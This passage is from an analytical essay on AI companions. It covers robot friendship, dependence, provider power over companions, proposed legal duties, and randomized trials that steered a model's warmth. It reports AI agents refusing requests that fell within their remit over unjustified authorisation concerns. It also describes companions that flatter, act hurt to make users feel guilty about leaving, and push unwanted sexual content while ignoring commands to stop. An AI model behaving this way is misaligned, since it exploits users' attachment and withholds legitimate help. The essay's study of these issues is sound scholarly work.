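Critics say that a robot has no inner life and so fails the first two conditions. Danaher replies that nobody has direct access to anyone's inner life. He argues that we judge whether human friends share our values by how they behave, so a robot that behaved the same way over time would meet the conditions equally well. He defends this position in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

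This reply overlooks a difference between friends and language models. A friend's kind words are good evidence of kindness partly because people's kind words usually come from feelings like our own. A language model produces kind words because its training favours them, whether or not it feels anything, so its words are weaker evidence. The podcaster Greenberg (2026), in *Our relationship to chatbots*, illustrates the worry by imagining a partner who is an actor following a script and will keep it up indefinitely. He would find this extremely disturbing. His guest Claire Boine, a scholar of technology law, adds that the actor takes away the other person's chance to make an informed decision about whether to stay.

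Boine's point applies best to a user who doesn't know the truth. In a thesis on robot friendship, Hornsby distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend, whom she considers deluded, from those who knowingly pretend that it is. Those who pretend are playing an imaginative game, and nobody has deceived them. But people may move between believing and pretending.

Danaher's other reply, which he considers more important, is that even if a robot can never be an Aristotelian friend, it can be a friend of utility or pleasure, and those friendships have value without being mutual. A regular tennis partner might lie about his job and family without spoiling the tennis. Ryland's *It's Friendship, Jim, but Not as We Know It* argues similarly that friendship comes in degrees, and that people can already have some degree of it with social robots. Danaher's reply seems right, and it is all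 that the argument from choice requires, since adults may value a companion without having to prove that it is a true friend. It applies less well to users who call the companion a husband or a soulmate, because they value it as more than a friend of utility or pleasure.

Boine's deeper complaint is that a companion is not an "other". It has no needs, so its user never has to compromise or make sacrifices, which she thinks is how love makes people grow. Lee Rainie, who led the Elon University survey of American users, told the Hindustan Times that users value the bot because it makes no demands (*Are we giving up on each other when we befriend AI bots?*). Danaher anticipated a version of this complaint, that people will carry shallow habits into their human friendships, and thought it overstated. For example, a robot that helped an old person with daily care might let her meet her friends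 as an equal again. But that robot leaves the company to humans, so the example is weak evidence about a companion that provides the company itself.

Research could settle part of this dispute, such as whether people with AI companions become worse at compromise and, perhaps one day, whether an AI feels anything. It can't settle whether comfort is worth less when nobody feels the care behind it, because people who agree on every fact about Vera and her companion could still disagree about that.

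### Whether the preference is really the user's own

An adaptive preference is one that people form by adjusting to what they can get. If Vera is content with a chatbot because she has given up on finding friends nearby, her contentment is poor evidence that the arrangement is good for her. This objection is especially serious for a view that relies on what users endorse.

One reply is that everybody's preferences adapt. People grow to love the town they could afford and the job that happened to be open, and if adaptation made a choice invalid, few choices would be valid. A better reply is that taking away Vera's companion wouldn't bring her friends any closer. If her options are poor, respecting her means adding to them and leaving the companion alone until she has something she prefers.

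This defence works when the user's options were poor before the companion arrived, but not when the companion helped make them poor, as it may have done for Ines. Kirk and colleagues mean this second case when they write that preferences evolve through mutual influence. Defenders of choice therefore need to know whether the poor options or the companion came first for each user, and users may not remember this reliably.

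A choice that is free at the start may become less free. Boine uses the economics term "internality" for harm that people do to their later selves without foreseeing it. Stopping is easy when someone first downloads the app, and gets harder as affection grows. She says smokers can change brands if their usual one triples its price, but a person who loves one particular character can't switch. Olson's *You're in relationship with AI* describes a woman who had been in a relationship with ChatGPT for more than 18 months. Asked why she didn't stop, she said that she couldn't "delete him" and that it was "too late".

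Boine suggests asking users to opt in again from time to time, and preventing companies from changing the terms once people are hooked. Defenders of choice have good reason to accept both, because an informed renewal expresses a user's autonomy better than the choice she made when she downloaded the app. Renewal wouldn't have helped the woman in Olson's account much if she had just clicked "yes", so it would probably need to come with a break or an honest record of how her use had changed. How often attachment traps people is a factual question, but whether outsiders should respect a sincere "yes" from someone whose wants have narrowed is a question of value. Defenders of choice will usually say that outsiders should respect it.

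### Children and people in crisis

The argument depends on the user being an adult who can judge what is good for them. In *The age of AI companionship is here*, Stansbury (2026) objects that society normally sets thresholds for powerful experiences, such as minimum ages for driving and drinking, but has set almost none for AI companions. Stansbury, a psychologist who once counselled people with addictions, recalls patients saying that their drug understood them and didn't judge them. She opposes a ban and wants guardrails.

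Altman largely accepts this objection. In the same post in which he defended adults' freedom, he said that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their freedom and privacy, estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and apply the rules for under-18s when in doubt. He later wrote that the company would also treat users in a mental-health crisis "very different" from others, according to Futurism. The objection therefore limits the argument without refuting it, and the remaining dispute is over which users the argument covers and who decides.

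It is harder to tell which users are in crisis than which are too young. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a companion has a million adult users, 1% of them in crisis, and that its maker has software that detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The software would correctly flag 9,000 people and wrongly flag 49,500, so more than five in six of those flagged would be adults whom the argument from choice is meant to protect. It would also have to read everyone's intimate conversations.

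How much these wrong flags matter depends on what happens to the people flagged. Showing a helpline number to 49,500 people who don't need it does them very little harm. Replacing or shutting off a companion could do a great deal of harm, and might be worst for users who really are in crisis and have come to rely on it. A defender of user choice can accept gentle measures on weak evidence and insist on strong evidence for severe ones. Better detection would make that easier, but someone would still have to decide how many contented adults a company may inconvenience to protect one who is in danger.

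## The view that the company, not the relationship, is the problem

In practice, the company that runs a companion makes that decision, and it makes money from the adults concerned. Some critics think the problem starts there. They can accept that an AI changes its user, and that adults may choose such an AI, but still object that a business with its own interests controls one side of what seems to the user a private relationship. Others blame companies for presenting conversational AI as a companion at all.

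### Selling relief from loneliness

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) examine apps that companies sell for friendship, romance or well-being. They borrow the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a good life but gets in the way of one. A lonely person can become attached to a companion app in this way, coming to it for connection but giving it time and effort that she might have spent finding some.

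A user who made friends with a companion app's help would probably use the app less. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox, in which the developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims its product relieves. They accept that the interests of developer and user partly overlap, but these interests conflict when deeper attachment increases revenue and harms the user. Constant affirmation rewards users for confiding, and some come to depend on the app to manage their moods. The developer can also change the character or add a charge without asking the user. Muldoon and Parke share Kirk and colleagues' worry that companionship without friction will leave people less able to manage human relationships.

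The pricing gives this account some support. Many of these apps are free but charge for extras such as romantic or sexual content. Some users received unprompted voice messages that they had to pay to hear, with a note that sending one felt intimate. Muldoon and Parke also cite a study of Google Play reviews that found about 800 reports of Replika characters introducing unwanted sexual content and ignoring commands to stop. Reviews can't show how common this was or whether anyone at the company intended it, but charging users to hear unprompted messages is harder to explain as an accident.

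Advertising could strengthen this incentive. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of talk adds computing costs but no direct revenue, whereas advertisers pay for users' attention. Muldoon and Parke cite an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents an hour from subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising. On those figures, someone who talks for two hours every evening would bring in about $22 a year now and $110 with advertising. A companion's product tip might also sound like a friend's advice.

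They also argue that many companions follow an old stereotype of women as always available to care for others, and that some apps let users customise ethnicity like any other trait. Subscription tiers let users buy more intimacy from a character that can't refuse or ask for anything back. They worry that this may change what people expect of human partners, though they are predicting this and haven't shown it.

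Muldoon and Parke say that these dynamics don't affect every user. They leave out general assistants because the companies that make them have markedly different financial incentives. That is a large omission, since most people who look for company from an AI use a general assistant, as Ines does.

### The power to rewrite one party

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) objects to the provider's power over the companion. His objection would still apply if the provider were a non-profit with no financial interest in users' loneliness. The provider is a third party to a relationship that seems to involve only the user and the AI, and it has what he calls constitutive control. It determines how the companion responds, can change this without resistance, and can end the companion altogether. An employer may shape how a friend behaves at work,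 but nobody outside a human friendship has all three powers over the friend.

Lange then sets out three conditions that the norms of personal relationships take for granted:

- independence: what each party contributes comes from that party, not from an outsider's specifications;
- non-control: no outsider can alter at will how either party behaves in the relationship;
- non-substitutability: no outsider can replace or remake one party while the relationship formally continues.

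Two friends meet all three conditions, even though upbringing and culture shaped them both, but an AI companion meets none. Its replies vary only within limits that the provider set and can change, and after an update a new model may continue the same chat history. Lange considers a nanny as a possible counterexample, since parents also set the terms of her relationship with their child. They can ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but they can't rewrite her temperament. If they dislike it, they have to hire someone else, and the child starts a new relationship.

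The provider can change the AI companion a user has a relationship with, and the user can't hold the provider to account within the conversation. Lange calls this unilateral relationship revision power. He compares it to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a hidden Cyrano supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, challenging Christian would be pointless because the words aren't his, and her reproach wouldn't reach Cyrano.

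Lange argues that the wrong lies in combining this power with a design that invites people to expect commitment. The power isn't wrong by itself, since a novelist has it over a character that readers love. His first step is the principle that people who deliberately lead others to rely on them take on obligations. If a financial firm scripts its advisers' attentive phone calls until a client confides her fears, it can't excuse itself by saying that she chose to trust it or by pointing to a disclaimer in the contract. He then supposes that the firm honours every term of the contract but goes on encouraging this closeness while keeping the power to swap the adviser or end the service. He thinks this is still wrong, because the firm keeps creating expectations of stability that its own structure can't guarantee. He calls the wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it is a weighty reason against such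 designs, though other reasons could outweigh it.

Lange argues that the company's power damages trust. If Ines tells a friend that she is depressed, the friend sees her distress, has probably confided in her too, and would have to face her after telling anyone else. All of that depends on the person she trusts being the one who has to answer to her. When she confides in her assistant, it replies, but the company decides what happens to her confidences and what the assistant will be like next month. So a caring reply commits nobody in the conversation to anything, which Lange calls normative hollowing. The company has power over her secrets but doesn't have to face her, which he calls displaced vulnerability.

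If the company changes the assistant for the worse, nobody in the conversation can admit the wrong or win back the user's trust. The assistant might apologise for joking about marriage after she asked it not to, but if it apologised for an update, the apology wouldn't come from whoever made the change. Lange calls this structural irreconcilability and argues that even reversing the update wouldn't repair the breach, because the reversal would be one more product decision.

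A company's power to change everyone's assistant at once is hard to dispute, but it can also protect users. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o much more flattering, and the company was able to reverse it within days only because it had this power.

Lange's claim about expectations is more open to doubt. He holds that design leads people to expect commitment even when they know they are talking to software, but users probably differ a good deal in this. People also trust many organisations that they can't confront in conversation. A patient whose hospital leaks her records, for example, can complain to a regulator or sue. Lange partly accepts this, since he wants outside constraints on providers, but he thinks they would only mitigate the problem.

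A weaker form of his argument applies to general assistants. If a provider, such as Ines's, can foresee that people will use its assistant as a companion, it must either design the assistant to disengage from such use or accept the obligations that come with allowing it.

### The case for a tool

Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, object to presenting AI as a companion. They think that when fluent, sympathetic replies lead people to treat the system as a social being, everyone is misled, because the empathy is simulated, and vulnerable users are especially at risk. Constant agreement can strengthen what a user already believes, including delusions.

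Like Kirk and colleagues, they trace these effects partly to training that rewards pleasing replies, and they think even people who mostly want help with tasks are at risk. They would treat conversational AI mainly as a tool that supports human care and doesn't replace it. A stricter version would forbid systems from simulating feelings. The argument draws on existing research from several fields, which makes the mechanisms plausible but doesn't show how often they operate in ordinary users.

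Calling the system a tool may also understate what its maker owes users. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) notes that hammers and stoves owe nobody loyalty, but argues that a system that advises someone on every part of her life and adapts to her psychology is too different from them to be exempt. The legal scholar Clare Huntington, quoted in Columbia University's *The Law of Attachment*, calls AI companionship "a new kind of relationship" and thinks that regulating it only as a product or a service starts from the wrong perspective. Both positions are compatible with much of the tool-only view, since a company could design its system to behave like a tool and still owe something to people who grow attached to it.

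### What each argument would change

Few remedies answer all three complaints.

| Change | Companies profit from loneliness | The provider can rewrite the companion | The companion frame misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit ownership | Removes much of the motive | No effect | No effect |
| Duty of loyalty | Limits it | Limits it | Little effect |
| Commitments about versions | Little effect | Limits it | No effect |
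| No simulated feelings | Leaves less to sell | Lowers users' expectations | Removes much of it |
| Companion on the user's own computer | Removes the running income | Removes it | No effect |

Muldoon and Parke think ownership matters most. They see companion apps as moving into a gap left by government cuts to mental health services and community life, so their view suggests rebuilding those as well as reforming the apps.

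Lange proposes that a companion shouldn't tell users it will always be there unless the provider commits to keeping that promise. He wants providers to consider independent review of updates that affect established relationships, and to give users notice of changes to a companion's personality and time to opt out. A provider that closes a service should help users take their history with them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) adds that companies should preserve shared history across upgrades and not make older companions worse to push users into upgrading. One drawback of such commitments is that a company that promised to keep a version running would also have to keep its faults.

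The law treats lawyers, doctors and trustees as fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests ahead of their own, disclose conflicts and keep confidences. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks explains why an earlier proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries never took hold. Platforms had no defined purpose, and users did not delegate much to them or rely on them as clients rely on lawyers. Companies that market AI as a therapist or companion invite that kind of reliance. Marks argues that courts should bar these companies from taking kickbacks and exploiting emotional reliance, regardless of their terms of service.

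Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) argue in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* for a broader duty of care, because rules about particular harms leave the company's power over intimacy in place. They expect companies to press for precise rules, as happened when British lawmakers narrowed a planned general duty for online platforms. Gordon-Tapiero's *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* proposes product liability instead, which would let courts find a companion defective if its maker designed it to encourage dependence.

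### Replies to the critics

Human professionals work for institutions too. A clinic sets its therapist's hours and can dismiss her, but it can't rewrite her as a company can rewrite a companion, and she has duties to her patients as well as to her employer. Some human jobs are closer to a companion's position, such as that of an adviser who follows a script, and in those cases Lange places the obligations on the firm. The comparison therefore supports the case for duties of loyalty more than it answers the critics, because such duties are part of why people can trust a clinic.

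A user could also escape the company by running a downloaded model as a companion on her own computer. Lange accepts that his objection wouldn't apply, because no outsider could revise the companion. But if Ines had the same assistant on her laptop, her six months could go exactly as they did, and the invitations would still stop even though nobody earned anything from her evenings. This is the best evidence in the argument that the company isn't the whole problem. A critic of the companies can answer that a developer had already trained the downloaded model to please its raters. That reply fits Maurich Novelli and colleagues' account better than Lange's.

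A duty of loyalty is clearest where it forbids something. Secretly taking money to recommend a lender is disloyal on any view of what is good for the user. A duty to act in the user's best interests is harder to apply, because someone has to decide what those are. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) avoids most of this difficulty by limiting the duty to the task a user has delegated to an AI agent, such as booking a trip. That approach doesn't cover Ines's case, because she hadn't delegated a task when she chatted until midnight.

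Erickson suggests weighing how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people. The harm to Ines was gradual, uncertain and mostly her own, so these considerations would give her assistant little reason to step in. The choice between her present and future selves would still be as hard as Kirk and colleagues found it. A system can also be too careful. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a set of 47 scenarios for testing whether AI agents meet fiduciary duties, found cases where the model refused requests within its remit because of authorisation concerns that the scenario didn't justify.

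People like Vera, who has few other sources of company, are a difficulty for the tool-only position. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of how people use companions and assistants, cautions that strictly tool-like design may inhibit emotional engagement that benefits users. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) suggests that reminding people an AI has no mind might harm those who get meaningful support from it. Neither of these is a measured effect of a colder design. Fraser and colleagues point to the backlash when OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's emotional manner, but the people who protested were already attached to it, so their distress doesn't show that newcomers would be worse off with a plainer system.

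Part of the answer may be for an assistant to be warm without pretence, for example by being kind about Ines's bad day without claiming to have missed her. Users would probably differ in how much comfort they still got, and someone who calls the companion a husband might get very little. A company that imposed the change on existing users would also be rewriting their companions without their agreement, which is what Lange objects to. It could start with new users instead, and give everyone else notice and time.

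## Does the companion's design cause dependence?

People who argue for a plainer assistant assume that warmth makes users dependent. If lonely people would come to depend on any system that answered them at midnight, making the assistant less warm would do little to prevent dependence. Testing this requires giving similar people companions that differ in warmth, as Kirk and colleagues did in their trials. Researchers also have to define dependence, because the word covers several different conditions.

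### Attachment, reliance, emotional dependence and addiction

Attachment is an emotional bond in which someone seeks closeness and comfort from a particular other and finds separation distressing. Most people have these bonds and benefit from them. Reliance means regularly using something because it meets a need, as people rely on a good doctor. Emotional dependence is a need for the AI's company or comfort that continues when the AI no longer pleases or helps the person, or that crowds out other things. Addiction is more severe. People lose control of what they do, continue despite serious harm, and often become ill or distressed when they stop.

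Ines relied on her assistant by the second month, when she was asking it about her colleague most evenings. She was probably attached to it by the fifth, when she wrote that nobody else understood her. By the sixth, she was losing sleep and had stopped calling her sister, which suggests emotional dependence. Nothing in her story shows addiction, because she never tried to stop using it.

Researchers mostly measure these conditions with questionnaires, and contented users can score highly on all of them.

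| Condition | What a typical question asks | Who might say yes without having a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Are you sad that this week's conversations are over? | Someone who had a pleasant week |
| Reliance | Have you acted on the AI's advice? | Anyone who got good advice |
| Emotional dependence | Do you crave contact with the AI? | Someone with an enjoyable new hobby |
| Addiction | Have you tried to cut down and failed? | Someone whose employer keeps adding AI tools |

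Many of the questions used to measure dependence come from older scales for other things. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, took items about craving from a scale for close human relationships and replaced the partner with an AI. *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, a study of AI and work, adapted eight items from a smartphone addiction scale. One asks whether people feel anxious and upset when they can't use AI. An accountant who needs AI to meet a deadline could agree with that without being emotionally attached to it.

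*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also warns that such scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students* reports that some newer questionnaires separate the two. Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of either kind of dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that two people can use a chatbot for similar amounts of time, though one casually enjoys it and the other needs it to manage distress.

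Five of eight studies of emotional dependence in the review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* used addiction measures, although they were studying something closer to attachment. A headline figure for "AI addiction" may therefore include people who are fond of a chatbot or need one for work.

### Whether the bond is attachment or addiction

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that people's bonds with AI companions are attachment in the full psychological sense and can be unusually strong. Psychologists look for four signs of attachment: people stay close to the other party, suffer when separated, go to it for comfort (a "safe haven"), and draw enough security from it to do other things (a "secure base"). De Freitas finds evidence of all four. In interviews, 14 Replika users described talking to the app every day, and some kept it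 open while they worked. In a survey, Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet.

He attributes the strength of the bond to companions combining features that other objects of attachment have separately. A celebrity doesn't answer, a pet can't put sympathy into words, and a friend isn't always available or patient. When Replika users rated how close they felt to various people and things, they put the companion ahead of everyone except a family member, but ChatGPT users put the assistant below all their human relationships.

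That contrast suggests that design matters but can't prove it. People who choose Replika are probably already looking for closeness, so the two groups may have differed before they used either app.

Of the four signs of attachment, the secure base has the weakest evidence, as De Freitas says himself. That evidence includes a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion felt more connected to their university. Without a secure base, the other three signs are less distinctive. Many people keep a phone within reach, turn to it when upset and panic when they lose it, but few psychologists would call the phone an attachment figure.

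De Freitas adds a mechanism that phones lack. A companion can seem to need looking after, for example by sounding hurt when the user says goodbye, so a user who leaves gives up comfort and may also feel they are abandoning someone. He makes the testable prediction that guilt and a sense of responsibility will help explain why some users see less of other people, even after researchers account for the comfort they get.

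Other researchers use the term addiction. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, propose treating heavy chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction, like gambling. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research suggesting that chatbots encourage addiction by granting almost any request instantly, and that their design could be partly to blame. Critics of the label reply that few studies show users suffering serious consequences.

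The evidence for withdrawal is ambiguous too. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* likens Replika users' grief and anger at losing erotic role play to withdrawal, but acknowledges that these reactions may not be clinically diagnosable. People also feel grief and anger when they lose someone, so the users' posts could also be evidence of attachment.

*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, suggests a way to tell a strong bond from a harmful one. It proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for cases where people repeatedly fail to adapt when a particular AI relationship changes, and their daily lives suffer as a result. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not a newly identified syndrome.

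The evidence reasonably supports the claim that some users become attached in the everyday sense and that a few can't control their use, but it doesn't establish a distinct addiction. Calling this attachment or addiction wouldn't show what part the design plays, because people can become attached to things that nobody designed to cause attachment.

### How the trials set the dose

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary a model's warmth as precisely as a drug trial varies a dose. They changed the model's internal activity rather than instructing it to be friendlier, because users can talk a model out of its instructions.

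As a language model processes a text, it represents each fragment of a word as a long list of numbers and passes that list through a series of layers, which transform it. A steering vector is another list of numbers that researchers add at one of the layers:

new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how strongly the vector is applied. To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had AI models write thousands of test cases, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. A training program then adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and relationship-avoiding ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The researchers applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta.

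The five doses ran in steps of 0.5 from −1, where the model was cold and formal, through 0, where it behaved as usual, to +1, where it was warmest and most personal. In simulated conversations where a user suddenly asked for a close friend or a mere tool, models that had only been told how to behave shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people perceived more warmth as the dose rose, and the replies stayed coherent.

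But the model also became more sycophantic as it became warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trials used. The trials therefore can't show whether people responded to the warmth or the flattery.

The trials ran between April and June 2025 with 3,534 British adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a subject (their own emotional lives or British policy debates), and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

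### Liking fell while wanting grew

People found the warm models (those with a positive dose) more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap shrank from 11 points on a 0 to 100 scale after the first conversation to 4 points after the twentieth. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm models, and the rest from other people growing to like the cold ones. Over the month, people also rated the warm models 5.4 points more likeable on average, but no more helpful.

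Wanting, by contrast, increased. The trials measured separation distress by asking participants each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. Across all the groups, they rose by 1.9 points a week, and a little faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

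Growing attachment and fading excitement needn't be a bad sign, since both happen in good marriages. But people in good marriages also come to feel better understood. Here, people felt more understood by the warm models on average, but that feeling declined over the month with all the models, and faster with the warm ones.

Engagement, attachment, the sense of the AI as a friend and the intention to seek AI company in future all peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower for the warmest model. That model put some people off, perhaps because a program claiming a life story and strong emotions seemed wrong to them. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of about 0.28, which is closer to the peak than to either extreme.

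This makes the problem harder to fix. A rule against extreme emotional display would still allow the level that creates the most attachment. A company that tuned its model to users' ratings could also end up near that level without meaning to create attachment, because ratings and attachment peak at the same level.

Saying you are sad takes no effort, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% chose it. Those who did had reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 points against 35.9). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session.

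However, some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity rather than attachment. People who had talked to the coldest model also said goodbye quite often, so the warm and cold groups as a whole didn't differ reliably.

Talking about emotional matters raised reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for warmth, and the gap grew over the month. Emotional conversations also raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points, compared with 5.8 for warmth. An assistant's maker controls how warm it is, but in ordinary life users mostly choose what to talk about.

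Participants could tell whether their AI remembered them, but memory made no difference to how much they liked it and had mostly no effect on attachment. It did make the AI seem slightly more like a friend. Kirk and colleagues suggest that warmth may create an illusion of being known. Among people whose AI had no memory, those with warm models were more likely to think it remembered them.

Four weeks of talking to warm models did not improve people's emotional or social health. The warmth lifted their mood just after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed emotional matters ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. Warm models also made people see their AI as more of a friend (by 14.5 points) and made AI in general seem more conscious to them (by 11 points). They raised belief that AI really is conscious by 4.9 points.

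### What "one extra case per 23 people" means

Averages can hide people who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed. They sorted people into four profiles by the direction of the two trends.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2%: growing engagement | 13.8%: satisfied without craving more |
| Liking fell | 23.0%: signs of dependence | 18.1%: losing interest |

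The 23.0% wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that researchers also see in addiction. It was more common with the warm models, with an odds ratio of 1.28. Odds compare how many people have something with how many don't, so the ratio doesn't mean that 28% more people were affected. Converting it into people takes a starting rate, and a rate of about 21% among users of the cold models reproduces the published result:

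1. If 21 people in 100 show the pattern with a cold model, the odds are 21 to 79, or 0.266.
2. Multiplying by 1.28 gives odds of 0.340 with a warm model.
3. Odds of 0.340 correspond to a share of 0.340 ÷ 1.340, or 25.4%.
4. The difference is 4.4 percentage points, and 1 ÷ 0.044 is about 23.

So if 2,300 people used a warm model instead of a cold one, about 100 more of them, or one in 23, would show the pattern. About 480 would have shown it anyway. The increase depends on how common the pattern is with a cold model. If that rate were 5%, the same odds ratio would mean one extra case per 76 people. Kirk and colleagues found one extra case per 11 people when they compared people who discussed emotional matters with a warm model against people who discussed policy with a cold one.

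Epidemiologists call this figure the "number needed to harm", which is misleading here because the pattern isn't a harm in itself. Someone whose liking fell slightly while her sadness at stopping rose slightly counts the same as someone whose feelings changed a great deal. The evidence for the difference is also modest. Kirk and colleagues tested only for an increase in risk and got a p-value of 0.025. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance.

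### How far the result reaches

Because participants were randomly assigned, differences between them can't easily explain why the warm models caused more separation distress than the cold ones, at least in these conditions. But the trials measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and they fixed how often people talked to the AI, so nobody could stay up late or cancel plans for it. The trials could therefore detect whether people wanted more time with the AI but not whether it crowded out other things, which is half of what emotional dependence means.

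The study also compared models steered to be warm with models steered to be cold. Few companies sell cold ones, so the difference between two real products would probably be smaller. But Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than the leading commercial models of its time, which might be better companions, and the study lasted only four weeks, while some people use a companion for months or years. The real effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured.

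The comparison between a month and a single session is weaker still, because Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one study or the other. The doubled odds of a goodbye fit the idea that repeated use builds attachment but don't prove it.

### What loneliness contributes

Outside a trial, lonely people choose companions more often than others do. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that Stanford researchers studied more than 1,000 Character.AI users and found that those with smaller social networks were more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that loneliness was consistently associated with emotional dependence, as were social anxiety and an anxious attachment style in some studies. A survey described in *Human 2.0?* linked overreliance on AI friends to loneliness, fear of social judgement, and a belief that the AI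 was doing the user good.

This could mean that loneliness causes the dependence and the design merely benefits from it. The effect could also run in both directions, as Kirk and colleagues suggested in their essay. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes a study in which lonely people were more likely to later use chatbots for company, and that use preceded more loneliness. The researchers urged caution because the analysis was exploratory and relied on self-reports.

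Loneliness can't explain the difference between doses in Kirk and colleagues' trial, because random assignment spread lonely people across all of them. It may explain some of the 21% who showed the pattern even with a cold model, and it may determine who is most at risk from a warm one. The trial's main results are averages over a general population, and someone in Ines's position could react more strongly than average.

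The explanations based on loneliness and on design are therefore compatible. Loneliness seems to influence who starts using a companion and what they talk to it about, and the design influences how hard it is to stop wanting the companion.

### How dependence feels to teenagers

Trials measure average effects, which reveal little about what dependence is like. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines 3,930 Reddit posts that an AI model judged to be by teenagers, though nobody verified the writers' ages. The search favoured posts that combined attachment with distress, or overuse with attempts at recovery, so the study can't show how common such experiences are. The paper paraphrases the posts to protect the writers.

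One poster used the chatbot almost every day and gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people for it. Another woke to find the site down and had a panic attack. A third, with exams close, kept choosing the chatbot over revision despite knowing the possible consequences. One student did well in several hard classes but took no pleasure in it because the chatbot was always on their mind.

These accounts fit the definition of emotional dependence better than a rise in a sadness score does, and some sound like loss of control. An earlier study of teenagers on Character.AI found a similar progression, according to Neuroscience News' *Teens Struggle to Break Up with Their AI Chatbots*. Use that seemed harmless or helpful at first grew into an attachment that the researchers thought was as hard to break as an addiction.

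Namvarpour and colleagues trace the pull to three qualities of companions:

- The companion answers at once, in words that fit the moment. One user found that this made real people harder to be satisfied with.
- It seems to share a past with the user. Some posters wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and punctuation back after a change.
- It seems to be someone. A user whose chatbot acted upset about absences felt guilty about pursuing a classmate, although they knew that the chatbot wasn't real.

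De Freitas's account of caregiving would predict that guilt. The companion's apparent needs affected the user even though the user wasn't deceived, so a reminder that the companion is software may not be enough to protect people.

The importance of a shared past is harder to reconcile with the trial, where memory had almost no effect. A warm manner may be enough to start a bond within four weeks, while memory may matter more to people who already have one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the posters who kept reminding a character of forgotten details, since they were already attached to it.

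The same qualities also helped some of these teenagers. One practised romantic conversations with an AI and then found the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns in a chat and came to understand their own gender better. These are examples of the secure base, for which De Freitas had little evidence.

### What would settle the question

A better trial would let people use the companion as much as they liked and follow them for at least six months. It would compare versions that companies might really sell, such as a model's usual manner and a slightly plainer one, with the same amount of flattery in both. It would recruit enough lonely people to see whether they react differently from other people. Researchers would record feelings, sleep, time with friends and failed attempts to cut down, and would ask about practical and emotional need separately.

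Very little existing work does this. RC Trust's *Only time will tell* describes a review of 17 longitudinal studies of AI companionship, most of which only compared people at the start and end of the study. Two measurements can't show whether wanting outlasts liking, because that depends on which changes first.

Another obstacle is the number of people a trial needs. It needs about 1,450 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 21% to 25.4% with the usual two-sided test. Kirk and colleagues had about 800 in each group. If the difference between two real products were half as large, the trial would need about four times as many people, or nearly 6,000 in each group. Few university teams could follow that many people for half a year, but a large AI company could.

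Researchers can't ethically try to make people dependent, but they could test whether changing the design helps people cut down. They could recruit heavy users who want to use their companion less and randomly give half of them a version that never acts hurt or claims to miss them. If those users found it easier to stop and saw more of their friends, the design would be part of the cause. If both groups carried on as before, the cause would more likely be the users' circumstances or the companion's constant availability.

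## Does long use leave people better or worse off?

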